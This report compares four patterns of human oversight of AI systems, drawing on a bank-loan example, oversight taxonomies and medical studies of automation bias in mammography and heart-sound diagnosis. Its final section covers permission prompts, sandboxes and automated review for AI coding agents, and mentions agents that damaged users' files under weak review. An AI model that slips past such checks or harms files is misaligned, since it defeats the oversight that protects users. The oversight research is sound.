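# Four patterns of human oversight for AI systems: review before action, review after action, override and fallback

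## Four patterns that are all called human oversight

Human oversight of an AI system means that people watch what the system produces and can correct it, stop it or take over from it. Banks, hospitals, welfare offices, police forces and operators of self-driving cars use it as a safeguard, and the law requires it for some high-risk systems. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, gives a typical definition in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025): oversight is the active involvement of at least one human operator who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene if necessary.

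An affected person would still want to know whether the operator sees every decision or one in a hundred, whether the review comes before the decision takes effect or a month later, and what happens to the decision if the operator is unavailable. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) observes that people often propose human oversight as a safeguard, while what it should entail is "typically unspecified". In practice the phrase covers four different arrangements, and the easiest way to tell them apart is to follow one decision through all of them.

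### One loan refusal, four arrangements

Suppose a bank uses an AI system to score loan applications, and one applicant's file still shows a debt she repaid two years ago. The system gives her a low score and produces a refusal, which is its output. The action is the step that puts the output into effect, in this case sending the letter that turns her down and closes her file.

Under review before action, the letter waits in a queue until a loan officer approves it. An officer who opens the file and finds the proof of repayment can stop the letter. If the officer is ill, nothing goes out and the applicant waits.

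Under review after action, the letter goes out within a minute. An officer looks at the file later because it was in a monthly sample, a routine check covers all refusals, or the applicant appealed. The bank can then reverse the refusal, but by then the applicant may have lost the flat she wanted to buy or taken a more expensive loan elsewhere. Reversibility, or how much of the harm the bank can still undo, usually decreases with time.

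Under override, the day's refusal letters appear on the officer's screen, and each goes out at six o'clock unless the officer stops it. The officer doesn't have to review any of them.

Under fallback, the system decides ordinary cases alone. It passes a file to the officer only when it cannot decide, for example because the declared income conflicts with other records. The officer also takes over when the system is down. A stale debt entry does not stop the system from deciding, because the file looks complete and the score is clearly low, so this applicant gets her letter without an officer opening her file.

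The four patterns differ in three ways: what happens if the human does nothing, whether the human acts before or after the output takes effect, and who starts the intervention.

| Pattern | If the human does nothing | When the human acts | Who starts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review before action | The output has no effect | Before the output takes effect | The workflow, for every output |
| Review after action | The output stands | After the output has taken effect | A schedule, a sample or an appeal |
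| Override | The output takes effect and the system carries on | Before or while the output takes effect | The human |
| Fallback | The case stalls, or the system goes into whatever safe state its designers provided | Before the system has settled the case | The system, or whoever finds that it must not continue |

The default test, the question of what happens if the human does nothing, is the most useful for telling the patterns apart. An outsider can often answer it from the software's settings, without judging how diligent the staff are. If nobody acts, the output is blocked under review before action but goes through under override and review after action. The last two differ in timing. An officer who watches the outgoing letters and recalls one a minute after dispatch is overriding the system, while an officer who opens the same letter in next month's sample is reviewing it after action.

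Who starts the intervention matters because override fails when the person does not notice a problem, while fallback fails when the system does not detect one. The EDPS warns that automated systems are often poorly equipped to detect the limits of their own abilities, and that even a system that detects high uncertainty may have no way to pass the case to a person.

None of the three questions shows whether the person adds anything. A loan officer can approve four hundred refusals in an afternoon without opening a file. Besides haste, one reason people do this is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when their own judgment or other evidence should have made them doubt it. The EDPS regards a decision as effectively automated when an operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, and borrows the term "quasi-automation" for this. Its example is a tool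 that Durham Constabulary, a police force in north-east England, introduced in 2017 to sort suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision and frequently followed the score. That alone is weak evidence of bias, since officers would also agree most of the time with a tool that was usually right. Cases in which the tool was wrong would provide better evidence.

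The order of steps within the review may matter. *Designing AI Support for Human Involvement in AI-assisted Decision Making* (Gomez, Cho and colleagues, 2024) reviews 105 articles and describes a sequential workflow, in which the person judges the case before seeing the AI's advice, and a concurrent one, in which the advice appears with the case. The EDPS thinks that delaying the advice can reduce automation bias. Both workflows are review before action, and the default test cannot distinguish them.

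### In, on and out of the loop

The older terms describe the human's position relative to a loop. A human in the loop takes an active part in the system's operation. A human on the loop supervises and steps in only when necessary. With the human out of the loop, the system runs without direct human intervention. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) summarises the terms this way and adds a fourth, human in command, for people who determine what the system does at a high level.

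Very roughly, "in the loop" corresponds to review before action and "on the loop" to override, but usage is too loose to rely on. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) point out that computer scientists use "human in the loop" for both an annotator who labels training examples for a learning system and a manager who could in theory override a hiring recommendation.

Product documentation also uses "human in the loop" for different patterns. Todoist's *Add Human in the Loop to your automation*, a help page for a to-do-list app, describes a confirmation step for high-impact actions such as bulk deletions. Every run that reaches the step pauses until the user answers, which is review before action. Brightspot, a maker of publishing software, has a setting with the same name for its AI agents, but that setting only allows an agent to pause if the work reaches a point that needs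 a person. Otherwise the agent runs without stopping, so this is fallback.

### Levels of automation

Human-factors engineers instead ranked systems by degree of automation. According to O'Reilly's *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan and Verplank proposed levels of automation in 1978 to counter the common view that a system was either automated or not. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, turned the idea into a framework for deciding which functions to automate and how far. In their framework, one system can have different levels of automation for different functions, such as a high level for gathering information and a low level for acting on it.

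*Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* (Cummings, 2014) reproduces the ten levels. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 2 it offers a complete set of options, at level 3 it narrows them to a few, and at level 4 it suggests one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto before it acts. At level 7 it acts and then informs the human, at level 8 it informs the human only if asked, and at level 9 only if it decides to. At level 10 it does everything and ignores the human.

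Baum and Laux argue that the human's role changes in kind between levels 5 and 6, although the step looks no larger than any other on the scale. The default test supports their argument, because when the officer is absent, no letters go out at level 5 and all of them go out at level 6. The bank could turn review before action into override by changing a single setting, with the same officer at the same screen.

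The upper levels matter for review after action because they determine what a reviewer can learn. At level 8, the officer has to know what to ask. At level 9, the officer sees only what the computer selects, which is a poor basis for checking it. Fallback fits the scale worst because no single level describes it. A bank that uses fallback runs at level 7 or higher for most applications and near level 1 for the rest.

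Cummings reports another criticism of the scale, that it focuses on who holds authority and neglects how people and computers might work together. But Cummings adds that the scale was never a rigid design rule and that it gave engineers a language for comparing designs. In a reply to a fellow researcher, Jamieson and Skraaning agree that models of this kind may fail to describe how operators behave in complex real systems. For this report, the useful part of the scale is the break between levels 5 and 6.

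### Gates and switches

Baum and Laux base their own taxonomy on that break and define its categories by what the person causes rather than by a spatial metaphor. A human is in the loop of a decision process if no run of the process can effectively generate an output without that person's contribution. They call this involvement constitutive and compare the person to a gate. A human is on the loop if the process yields an output by default without that person, but the person could intervene to prevent, modify or override the output or the process itself. They call this involvement corrective and compare the person to a switch.

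The word "effectively" clarifies who counts as a gate. If a refusal letter can't go out without a signature, the person who signs it is a gate, even if they sign mechanically. If the letter needs no signature and a supervisor just watches it go out, the supervisor makes no causal difference to that letter. Baum and Laux do not dismiss the watching, because the supervisor would have stopped the letter if it had been defective.

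Corrective involvement comes in three modes. In the synchronous mode, a person monitors the system in real time and can intervene immediately. In the asynchronous mode, a person periodically reviews logs or results and adjusts the system's parameters or triggers retraining to change its later behavior. In the anticipatory mode, which takes place before the system runs, a person sets limits on what it may do.

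In Baum and Laux's terms, review before action is constitutive, and override is synchronous corrective involvement. Review after action only partly matches their asynchronous mode, which they describe as aimed at the system's future behaviour and not at the decision under review. An officer who finds the repaid debt in a monthly sample can correct future behaviour by having someone repair the data feed. The officer can also reopen the applicant's case and grant the loan, which is what matters most to the applicant, but the asynchronous mode does not cover that. The natural fix is to treat the reopened case as a new process in which the officer reviews the decision before it takes effect.

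Anticipatory involvement matches none of the four patterns, because nobody handles individual outputs. For example, a credit committee may set the cut-off score, as long as it can inspect the results and revise the score. If nobody can revisit a choice while the system is in use, Baum and Laux count it as design. The committee may also decide which files the system must hand over, so anticipatory choices often set the conditions for fallback.

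The taxonomy has no separate category for fallback. Suppose we treat the bank's lending as one process. The officer is not in the loop, because most refusals go out without any officer. The officer is not on the loop either, because that would require every default run to produce an output without help, and the files that the system hands over wait until the officer acts. We can avoid this difficulty by dividing the process, since Baum and Laux stress that the label depends on where one draws the boundaries. Their example is a car that asks for confirmation before it changes lanes, picks its own route unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to intervene. If we divide the lending the same way, the officer becomes a gate for the hard files, and the easy ones have no human at all. That description is accurate, but it leaves out the sorting of files into hard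 and easy, on which the safety of the whole arrangement depends.

Baum and Laux also conclude that oversight proper is always corrective. An overseer must be systematically prepared and able to monitor the process and intervene so as to reduce risk substantially. A person who has to click "approve" before anything can happen is part of the process, so review before action would not be oversight. Most people use the term more widely. The EDPS, for example, includes approving and rejecting outputs among the tasks for which organisations should train their overseers. The wider usage does no harm as long as readers remember that a prepared supervisor who can intervene may protect people better than an inattentive reviewer who must approve each action.

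### A person who can only approve or halt

Chiodo and colleagues start from computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what machines can compute. They model human oversight as a machine that sometimes consults an "oracle", an outside source of answers, which here is the human. Their central notion is the "real query", a question to the human where the computation forks into branches that do not all lead to the same set of possible outputs. The human may also write an emergency stop, which halts the machine with no output, but this possibility does not count towards making a query real.

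This gives three kinds of arrangement. In trivial monitoring, the machine makes no real queries, and the human can only let it finish or stop it. Mathematically, the machine computes a total function, which fixes an output for every input regardless of the human. In an endpoint action, the machine makes one real query, at the end, and the human's answer is the output. This corresponds to a many-one reduction in logic. In an involved interaction, the machine makes more than one real query, possibly with no limit fixed in advance, and processes each answer before making the next query. This corresponds to a Turing reduction.

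Their example is a route planner. If it shows the driver one route to accept or reject, the driver is a trivial monitor. If it shows several and the driver picks one, that is an endpoint action. If the driver says "I want to visit my sibling" and the planner asks about dates, luggage and passengers before suggesting how to travel, perhaps by train, the interaction is involved. In lending, a clerk who can let a refusal go out or stop it is a trivial monitor, and an officer who uses the score to choose between a loan, a smaller loan and a refusal performs an endpoint action. For an involved interaction, Chiodo and colleagues imagine a system that asks during the assessment whether the applicant's postcode is relevant or what could stand in for a missing credit history.

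They prefer involved interaction because each real query gives the human a chance to catch a problem and reveals something about what the machine is doing. They concede that longer exchanges make it harder to establish whose contribution led to a bad result. They also admit that an arrangement can look more involved than it is. For example, a machine may ask the human for the sum of one and one, or ask a sensible question and ignore the answer.

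The two schemes differ on how to classify the clerk who can only approve or halt. Baum and Laux place this clerk in the loop because no letter goes out without the clerk's approval. Because the clerk has no influence on what the letter contains, Chiodo and colleagues call the clerk a trivial monitor, which they equate with a human on the loop who can only stop the process. The classifications differ because Baum and Laux ask whether an output can occur without the person, while Chiodo and colleagues ask whether the person can affect which output it is.

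Which question matters more depends on how much good a halt does. Halting the deletion of a customer database prevents the entire harm, so a clerk who can do nothing else is still a strong safeguard. Halting a loan refusal does little for the applicant, because she wants the loan and is left without a decision. The default test, like Baum and Laux, classifies the clerk's role as review before action, so a description of such a review should also state what the reviewer can do besides saying no.

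The rival scheme has its own weakness. Chiodo and colleagues hold that what prompted the human's input makes no computational difference, although they grant that it matters for safety, so their scheme does not clearly separate override from fallback. They mention a design in which humans perform the tasks that the machine cannot do reliably. This is plainly fallback, but they place it among the endpoint actions and trivial monitorings.

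Their scheme is better at describing a review that decays. SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, sold scores to banks, and the banks decided on the loans. On paper, that was an endpoint action. But the banks relied heavily on the score, and Chiodo and colleagues argue that this turned the arrangement back into trivial monitoring, because a lender that accepts everyone above a threshold and refuses everyone below it adds nothing the machine could not have computed. The causal definitions do not capture this decay, because under them a bank employee who must still act remains a gate throughout.

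### Time-outs, batches and double roles

Some arrangements look like one pattern but work like another. If the officer's screen has an "Approve" button but the software sends the letter when nobody responds within a day, the bank may well call this human approval in its policy, but it is level 6, an override with a deadline. In an example that Temporal, a maker of workflow software, gives for AI agents, a risky action waits for a person, and the workflow cancels it if the person rejects it or time runs out. That is review before action, though the screen could look identical to the officer's.

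Batch review is harder to classify. Suppose the bank collects a day's refusals and an officer reviews them that evening before they are released. Baum and Laux call periodic review "synchronous with latency", because their test is whether a person can intervene before the particular output takes effect, however long that takes. This puts batch review on the corrective side, which is hard to reconcile with their own rule about signatures. The officer is a gate if the batch cannot leave without the officer's release, and a switch if it leaves at midnight regardless. The term "batch review" covers both cases, so classifying a system requires knowing what happens to the batch when the officer is absent.

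Batch approval also lets an officer approve outputs without looking at them. If an officer opens 20 of 400 refusals and then releases the whole batch, the officer has approved all 400, but coverage, the share of outputs that a human looks at, is only 5 per cent. The EDPS describes sampling as inherently retrospective, a check on decisions already in force. Most sampling is, but an officer can also sample a batch before releasing it. The officer can then correct any errors found in the sample before they harm anyone, but errors in the 380 unopened files still go out with approval.

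The third difficulty arises when one person has two roles. The officer who approves individual refusals may also be responsible for noticing when the system starts to refuse too many people from one district. The officer must then judge, from the outside, a process they are part of. Baum and Laux accept that one person can hold both roles and that sometimes nobody else is available, but they warn of conflicts of interest and automation bias, because people who run a process can become too familiar with it to criticise it. They suggest two remedies. An organisation can assign the wider monitoring to someone else, much as Gaube and colleagues distinguish three layers of oversight: real-time oversight of single outputs, systemic oversight of performance over many cases, and compliance oversight of legal and contractual duties. Or the designers can make the software show the officer where their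 judgments differ from an independent benchmark. Baum and Laux acknowledge that neither remedy removes the conflict.

### Fallback for the operator, a human alternative for the applicant

Fallback keeps a task going. Gaube and colleagues describe handover, in which humans take over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence, and they note that a safe handover requires people who already understand the situation. The system or the organisation that runs it triggers the fallback, while the applicant has no say in it and may never learn that it happened.

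A human alternative lets the affected person reach a human being. The EDPS recommends clear appeal mechanisms, and EU data protection law gives people a right to ask for human intervention in certain automated decisions. The applicant requests the human involvement herself, and her reason may be unrelated to any limit the system could detect.

A bank can have fallback without a human alternative, or a human alternative without fallback. If it has only fallback, the woman with the repaid debt gets no help, because nothing triggered a handover of her file. If it has only a human alternative, she can contest the refusal, but the bank may have nobody ready to take over when the system goes down. The timing of the alternative also matters. If she can ask for a person at the outset, a loan officer decides her application instead of the system. If she can ask only after the refusal letter arrives,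 the alternative is review after action that the applicant has to start. It then works only for people who know there is something to contest, and the EDPS points out that people are not always aware that an automated system has made a decision about them.

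## Doctors who check an AI reading before they act

Review before action is the standard advice in medicine. The US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before using them, according to the BMJ (2026). For example, a radiologist who reads a mammogram with AI sees the software's assessment but personally decides whether the woman should come back for further tests.

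When a doctor checks every AI reading before acting, no output takes effect unseen, but the doctor may still miss a wrong one. AHRQ, the US government's agency for healthcare research and quality, calls the clinician "the final filter" and warns that people are not always effective and consistent reviewers. The safeguard therefore depends on the catch rate, the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer notices and corrects. Medical researchers can measure this rate using old cases whose true diagnosis they already know.

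### Errors removed and errors added

A reviewer can also do damage by overturning an output that was right. Let e be the share of outputs that are wrong, c the catch rate, and f the share of right outputs that the reviewer wrongly overturns. If every decision is simply right or wrong, the share of correct decisions after review is

(1 − e)(1 − f) + e × c

Review is more accurate than the AI alone only when e × c is larger than (1 − e) × f, where e is the AI's error rate, c is the share of its errors the reviewer corrects, and f is the share of its correct outputs the reviewer overturns. Suppose the AI is wrong in one case in ten and the reviewer corrects half of those errors. That adds five correct decisions per hundred cases, but overturning one correct output in eighteen cancels the gain. If the AI is more accurate, the reviewer can overturn fewer correct outputs before review does more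 harm than good.

*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Either an AI system or one of five radiologists marked the suspicious areas, and four other radiologists then confirmed the marks, dismissed them or added their own. The first reader was wrong in 446 of 1,760 readings, each of one breast. The second readers corrected 213 of those errors (48 per cent) and overturned 68 of the 1,314 correct readings (5 per cent). Accuracy rose from 75 to 83 per cent.

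The catch rate varied with the kind of error. Second readers corrected 49 per cent of false alarms but only 38 per cent of missed cancers. Among the AI's false alarms, they dismissed 63 per cent of marks on large harmless calcium deposits but only 21 per cent of those on benign masses. A single catch rate for a whole system can therefore be misleading.

The odds that these radiologists would overturn a wrong first opinion were about twice as high if it came from the AI as if it came from a colleague. Before the experiment, they had studied a one-page summary of the AI's common failures, which may partly explain the difference. They corrected an error in 19.1 per cent of all cases when the researchers told them whether the AI or a colleague had read first, and in 13.6 per cent when the researchers did not.

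### Heart sounds from a failing system

The AI in that experiment performed at the same level throughout. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested what doctors do when a good system breaks down. The 48 participants were 18 final-year medical students, 19 resident physicians and 11 more experienced doctors. Each listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified each sound as normal or abnormal, with a recommendation from an AI system. The researchers told them that the system had reached 96 per cent accuracy in validation.

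In fact the researchers had set the recommendations by hand. The recordings came in four blocks of ten, half of them normal, and the AI became less reliable with each block. In the last block the researchers also paired each sound with the visual display of a different recording, as an extra clue that something was badly wrong.

| Block | AI's accuracy | AI's errors | Participants' final accuracy |
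|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 1 false alarm | 81.5% |
| 2 | 60% | 3 false alarms, 1 missed abnormality | Above 60%, but below their unaided level |
| 3 | 50% | 3 false alarms, 2 missed abnormalities | Above 50%, but below their unaided level |
| 4 | 0% | 5 false alarms, 5 missed abnormalities | 58.3% |

In the first block, the participants did worse than the AI would have done alone. The formula implies that they ended up wrong on between 10 and 21 per cent of the recordings that the AI had classified correctly, depending on how often they caught its one error. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, an experiment on diagnosing changes in the gullet, examiners also disregarded a correct AI suggestion and reached a wrong diagnosis in 16 per cent of cases.

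Every AI recommendation in the last block was wrong, so the 58.3 per cent accuracy is also the share of errors that participants caught. Random guessing would have scored 50 per cent.

Afterwards, only 6 of the 48 participants reported that the system had become less reliable, and only 18 did so when the researchers asked directly about changes. Average trust in the system fell from 3.40 to 3.03 on a scale from 1 to 5, which is still about neutral. Schlicker and colleagues found no effect of professional experience, but with 11 experienced doctors in the sample, they could have detected only a large one.

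### Judging before seeing the answer

The experiment also tested a popular remedy. Half of the participants saw the AI's answer before they heard the recording. The other half had to classify the recording and rate their confidence first, and could revise their answer after seeing the AI's. Psychologists call this requirement cognitive forcing. Filippo Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, expects it to help, as does the EDPS. He tells trainees to form their own reading before they open the AI output, and in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* he calls this "the cheapest available protection" against anchoring on someone else's answer.

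Schlicker and colleagues expected the same, but judging first brought no overall improvement in accuracy. In the last block, the participants who judged first caught 52.1 per cent of the errors, and those who saw the AI's answer first caught 64.6 per cent. This is weak evidence that judging first does harm, because the gap is little more than one recording in ten and individual scores varied widely within both groups.

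The unaided accuracy of the group that judged first did not decline significantly over the four blocks, so its members could still hear the difference between a normal and an abnormal heart. In the last block, anyone who disagreed with the AI was right, so switching to its answer meant giving up a correct one. Enough members switched to pull the group's final accuracy below its unaided level.

Participants' confidence in their own judgment fell before their trust in the AI did. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the AI's advertised accuracy led participants to doubt themselves first. Deferring to the AI may even have been reasonable in any single case. Suppose a doctor is right 80 per cent of the time, the AI is right 96 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. Only the doctor is right in 3.2 per cent of cases (0.80 × 0.04), and only the AI is right in 19.2 per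 cent (0.20 × 0.96). When they disagree, the AI is right about six times out of seven.

The number of disagreements should have revealed the malfunction. The same doctor would disagree on about two recordings in ten with a system that was 96 per cent accurate, and on eight in ten with one that was always wrong. A busy doctor may not keep count, but software that stores each doctor's first judgment can count disagreements across a hospital. That is a good reason to ask doctors for their judgment before they see the AI's, even if doing so doesn't help with the current case. Pesapane recommends a similar written record, with a one-line note each time the radiologist's reading overrides the model's or the reverse. Schlicker and colleagues think hospitals and developers are better placed than a doctor under time pressure to detect a malfunction, because they can track shifts over many patients.

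### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

An earlier experiment found lower catch rates among specialists. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. A supposed AI system suggested a category for every image. Its first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the readers reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

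| Radiologists | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The right-hand column is again a catch rate, but it is not directly comparable with the heart-sound figure. BI-RADS has several categories, so a reader who rejects one wrong category may still choose another. More experienced readers caught more errors, but even the most experienced group, averaging more than 15 years of practice, caught fewer than half. *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, adds that readers also became faster as the session went on.

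All the readings in this experiment came with a suggestion, so it cannot show how the radiologists would have done on the same images without one. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, made that comparison with a commercial AI system and ten readers from the British screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers assessed 60 cases without AI, then the same 60 with AI six weeks later. On the 14 cancers that the AI had missed, median sensitivity (the share of cancers a reader finds) fell from 71 per cent without AI to 39 per cent with it. Eye-tracking showed that readers fixated slightly less often on these images when using the AI.

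On the AI's 14 false alarms, by contrast, readers did better with AI, correctly clearing 39 per cent of these cases with it and 21 per cent without it. A likely explanation is that readers can examine and reject a false mark, but have no mark to question when the AI misses a cancer. Every reader worked without AI first, so the order of the two rounds may have contributed to both results. But second readers in the study by Sossavi and colleagues also corrected missed cancers less often than false alarms.

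Doctors who read an image correctly may still act on a wrong AI estimate. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates on Clinical Decision-Making in Breast Imaging* describes a simulation in which trainee radiologists saw wrong AI risk estimates. Even when they had put the image in the correct category, they chose the patient's next step to fit the wrong estimate in 19.4 per cent of cases. These cases count as failures of a safeguard meant to stop wrong actions.

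Some laboratory results are positive. In an experiment reported by RSNA, 12 radiologists read the mammograms of 150 women, half of whom had cancer, and were more accurate with AI support than without it.

### One reader or two: the Swedish trial

The strongest evidence from practice comes from MASAI, a randomised trial within the Swedish national screening programme. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI.

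*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. The AI gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, which were 7.2 per cent of the total. On scans that scored 8 or higher, the AI also marked suspicious spots. The radiologists could see the score from the start, but the marks stayed hidden until they chose to display them, which they were told to do only at the end of the reading. The AI flagged roughly the top 1 per cent of scans as extra-high risk, and the radiologists were told to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

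By the default test, this procedure combines two arrangements. A recall required a radiologist's decision, so the AI's findings had no effect without review. The choice between one reader and two took effect without human approval. If the AI gave a low score to a scan with a cancer in it, only one radiologist read that scan, and that radiologist could see the score.

Radiologists using AI nevertheless found 338 cancers, or 6.4 per 1,000 women, compared with 262, or 5.0 per 1,000, under standard screening. The number of false alarms was almost the same, at 772 with AI and 765 under standard screening. Radiologists did 61,248 readings with AI, compared with 109,692 under standard screening, which reduced their reading workload by 44.2 per cent.

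The number of interval cancers is a better test of whether screening misses fewer cancers than the number it finds, since some of the additional cancers found might never have caused harm. Interval cancers are those that screening fails to detect and doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of the last one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the counts as 82 and 93. The difference of 12 per cent was not statistically significant, and the data fit anything from a reduction of 35 per cent to an increase of 18 per cent. This was enough to show, as the researchers had intended, that AI-supported screening led to at most 20 per cent more interval cancers. Screening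 detected a significantly higher share of cancers with AI, at 80.5 per cent against 73.8, and correctly cleared 98.5 per cent of healthy women in both groups.

The gain in detection may be smaller elsewhere. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of studies published between 2015 and 2025, compares the Swedish increase of 29 per cent with increases of 4 per cent in a trial that replaced one of two radiologists with AI and 14 per cent in a Korean study where a single radiologist read each scan. The three studies used AI in different ways, and the review advises against relying on an average of their results.

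### Why the results differ

The laboratory figures and the trial are consistent because they measure different things. A catch rate covers only the cases in which the AI is wrong, while the trial measured the result for all the women, and the AI was right about most of them. Radiologists who overlook most of the AI's misses can still find more cancers overall, as long as the AI misses few cancers and points out many that the radiologists would have overlooked on their own.

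Data from Germany show that such misses are rare in practice. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, studied 461,818 women at 12 screening sites, 260,739 of whom had at least one radiologist working with AI. In that group the software tagged 154,891 scans as normal, and radiologists later diagnosed 20 cancers among them, about one in 7,700. The true number of misses was probably higher, since the radiologists will have overlooked some too. Even so, AI errors were far more common in the experiments, where Dratsch and colleagues made 12 of 40 suggestions wrong and Taib and colleagues chose a set with AI errors in 28 of 60 cases.

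False alarms, by contrast, are common in practice, and radiologists often reject them. In the Swedish trial, they recalled only 38.9 per cent of the women in the AI's extra-high-risk group, although they had been told to recall all but the obvious false alarms. Hernström and colleagues credit these rejections with keeping the false-alarm rate low. The rejections are good evidence that the radiologists were really checking the AI's readings, but only for false alarms, which are the easier kind of error to catch.

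It is harder to assess how independently the radiologists judged the images. The Swedish radiologists read each image before displaying the marks, but they already knew the risk score. Hernström and colleagues intended the score to influence them, so that they would recall fewer healthy women with low scores and miss fewer cancers among women with high scores. Radiologists using the German software came closer to judging independently. When the software rated a scan highly suspicious, it displayed an alert with the suspicious region only after a radiologist had classified the scan as unsuspicious. Radiologists saw 2,233 such alerts and accepted 1,077, and 204 of the accepted alerts led to a cancer diagnosis.

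Judging first was associated with a clear benefit in Germany but brought none in the heart-sound study. The German evidence is weaker in one respect, because the radiologists chose when to use the AI, and some of the researchers work for Vara, the company that makes it. The two systems also gave doctors different kinds of help. The German software sent an alert only when it had found something the radiologist had not, and it showed the radiologist where to look again. The heart-sound system gave a one-word verdict on every recording. The consequences of accepting an error also differed, since a wrong alert sent the scan to a conference of several radiologists, while a wrong verdict on a heart sound became the final answer.

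The two studies also differed in feedback. Radiologists in the Swedish trial learned from follow-up tests which of the recalled women had cancer. The increase in detection was 20 per cent among the first 80,000 women and 29 per cent in the whole trial, and Hernström and colleagues think the radiologists may have learned to work with the AI and come to trust it more. In the heart-sound experiment, as its researchers describe it, participants were not told whether they had been right. Screening feedback covers only the women whom radiologists recall, though, and a cancer that both the AI and the radiologist miss may take two years to be found.

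Doctors in a clinic have less time to check a reading than participants in the heart-sound study, who could replay each recording as often as they liked. The German radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on a scan that the software had tagged as normal and 30 seconds on one without a tag. Such a tag is partly meant to let doctors read easy scans quickly, but that leaves little time to notice the rare scan that the software got wrong. The same pressure exists wherever people approve outputs at high volume.

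### What laboratory tasks cannot show

An experiment with many cancers and many AI errors may overstate how well reviewers do in routine work. Jeremy Wolfe, who studies visual search at Harvard Medical School, points out in Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that people miss a larger share of targets as targets become rarer. He puts the prevalence of breast cancer in North American screening at about 0.4 per cent. A radiologist whose AI misses a cancer once in several thousand scans may catch a smaller share of those misses than the volunteers did.

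Other features of the experiments may have made the reviewers look worse than they are. No patient depended on the answers. The participants in the heart-sound study did not have vital signs or a conversation with the patient, either of which might have exposed a wrong recommendation, and more than a third of them were still students. Dratsch and colleagues used a simulated AI system, and *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, cautions that their figures measure how radiologists respond to supposed AI advice and do not carry over directly to practice. Nobody knows which of these influences is stronger, so a laboratory catch rate is a poor estimate of the rate in a particular hospital. The hospital would have to measure its own, for example with seeded errors.

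A session of 40 recordings is also too short to show much about gradual change. Real malfunctions may be subtler than a fall from 90 per cent to zero, or may come and go. Because Schlicker and colleagues always presented the blocks in the same order and mismatched sound and picture only in the last one, they cannot separate the effect of the AI's decline from that of the mismatch. They also suggest that doctors who work with a highly accurate system for years may trust it more while their own diagnostic skills fade, which a single session cannot test.

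In the Swedish trial, the software failed to analyse 342 scans in the AI group, and those women received the standard reading by two radiologists. This fallback worked because the missing scores were obvious. A fault that produced plausible low scores would not have triggered it, and each of those scans would have gone to a single radiologist, who would have seen a reassuring score on the screen.

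## Permission prompts for AI coding agents

A coding agent is an AI system that writes software and acts on the programmer's computer by running commands, editing files and connecting to other services. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, long asked users to approve commands and file changes before they took effect. This is review before action at a far higher volume than a radiologist faces. One programmer quoted in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) said, "every 10 seconds I have to click something". In August 2026 Anthropic began sending these decisions to a second AI model by default, and this is now the starting mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

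### Where a prompt stops the agent

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a checkout page that charges some customers twice. The AI model reads the request and proposes a first step, such as a command that searches the project's files. A surrounding program runs the command and returns the result to the model, which proposes the next step. The model may edit a file, run the tests, read the error message and edit the file again. The loop continues until the model reports that it has finished or asks a question, or until the programmer interrupts. In Claude Code, this work usually lasts about 45 seconds, but Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that the longest one in a thousand of these runs lasted more than 45 minutes.

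When the model proposes a command, a permission prompt shows it to the programmer before it runs. The surrounding program waits for an answer and runs the command only if the programmer approves. If the programmer refuses, the model has to find another way or ask what to do.

Most steps need no prompt if the agent works in a sandbox, a closed-off area where it can edit the project's files but cannot reach the network or the rest of the computer. The agent then needs approval only for actions outside the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for OpenAI's internal use of its coding agent, Codex. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 would have interrupted the user.

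Users can judge only what the prompt shows them. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most prompts in commercial products show the raw command on a single line. The user sees what will run, but often not which files it will change or whether anyone could restore them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents' handling of files and finds that weak user review was a factor in 105. Automatic approval was a factor in 80 and an uninformative prompt in 31.

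### Approval rates and catch rates

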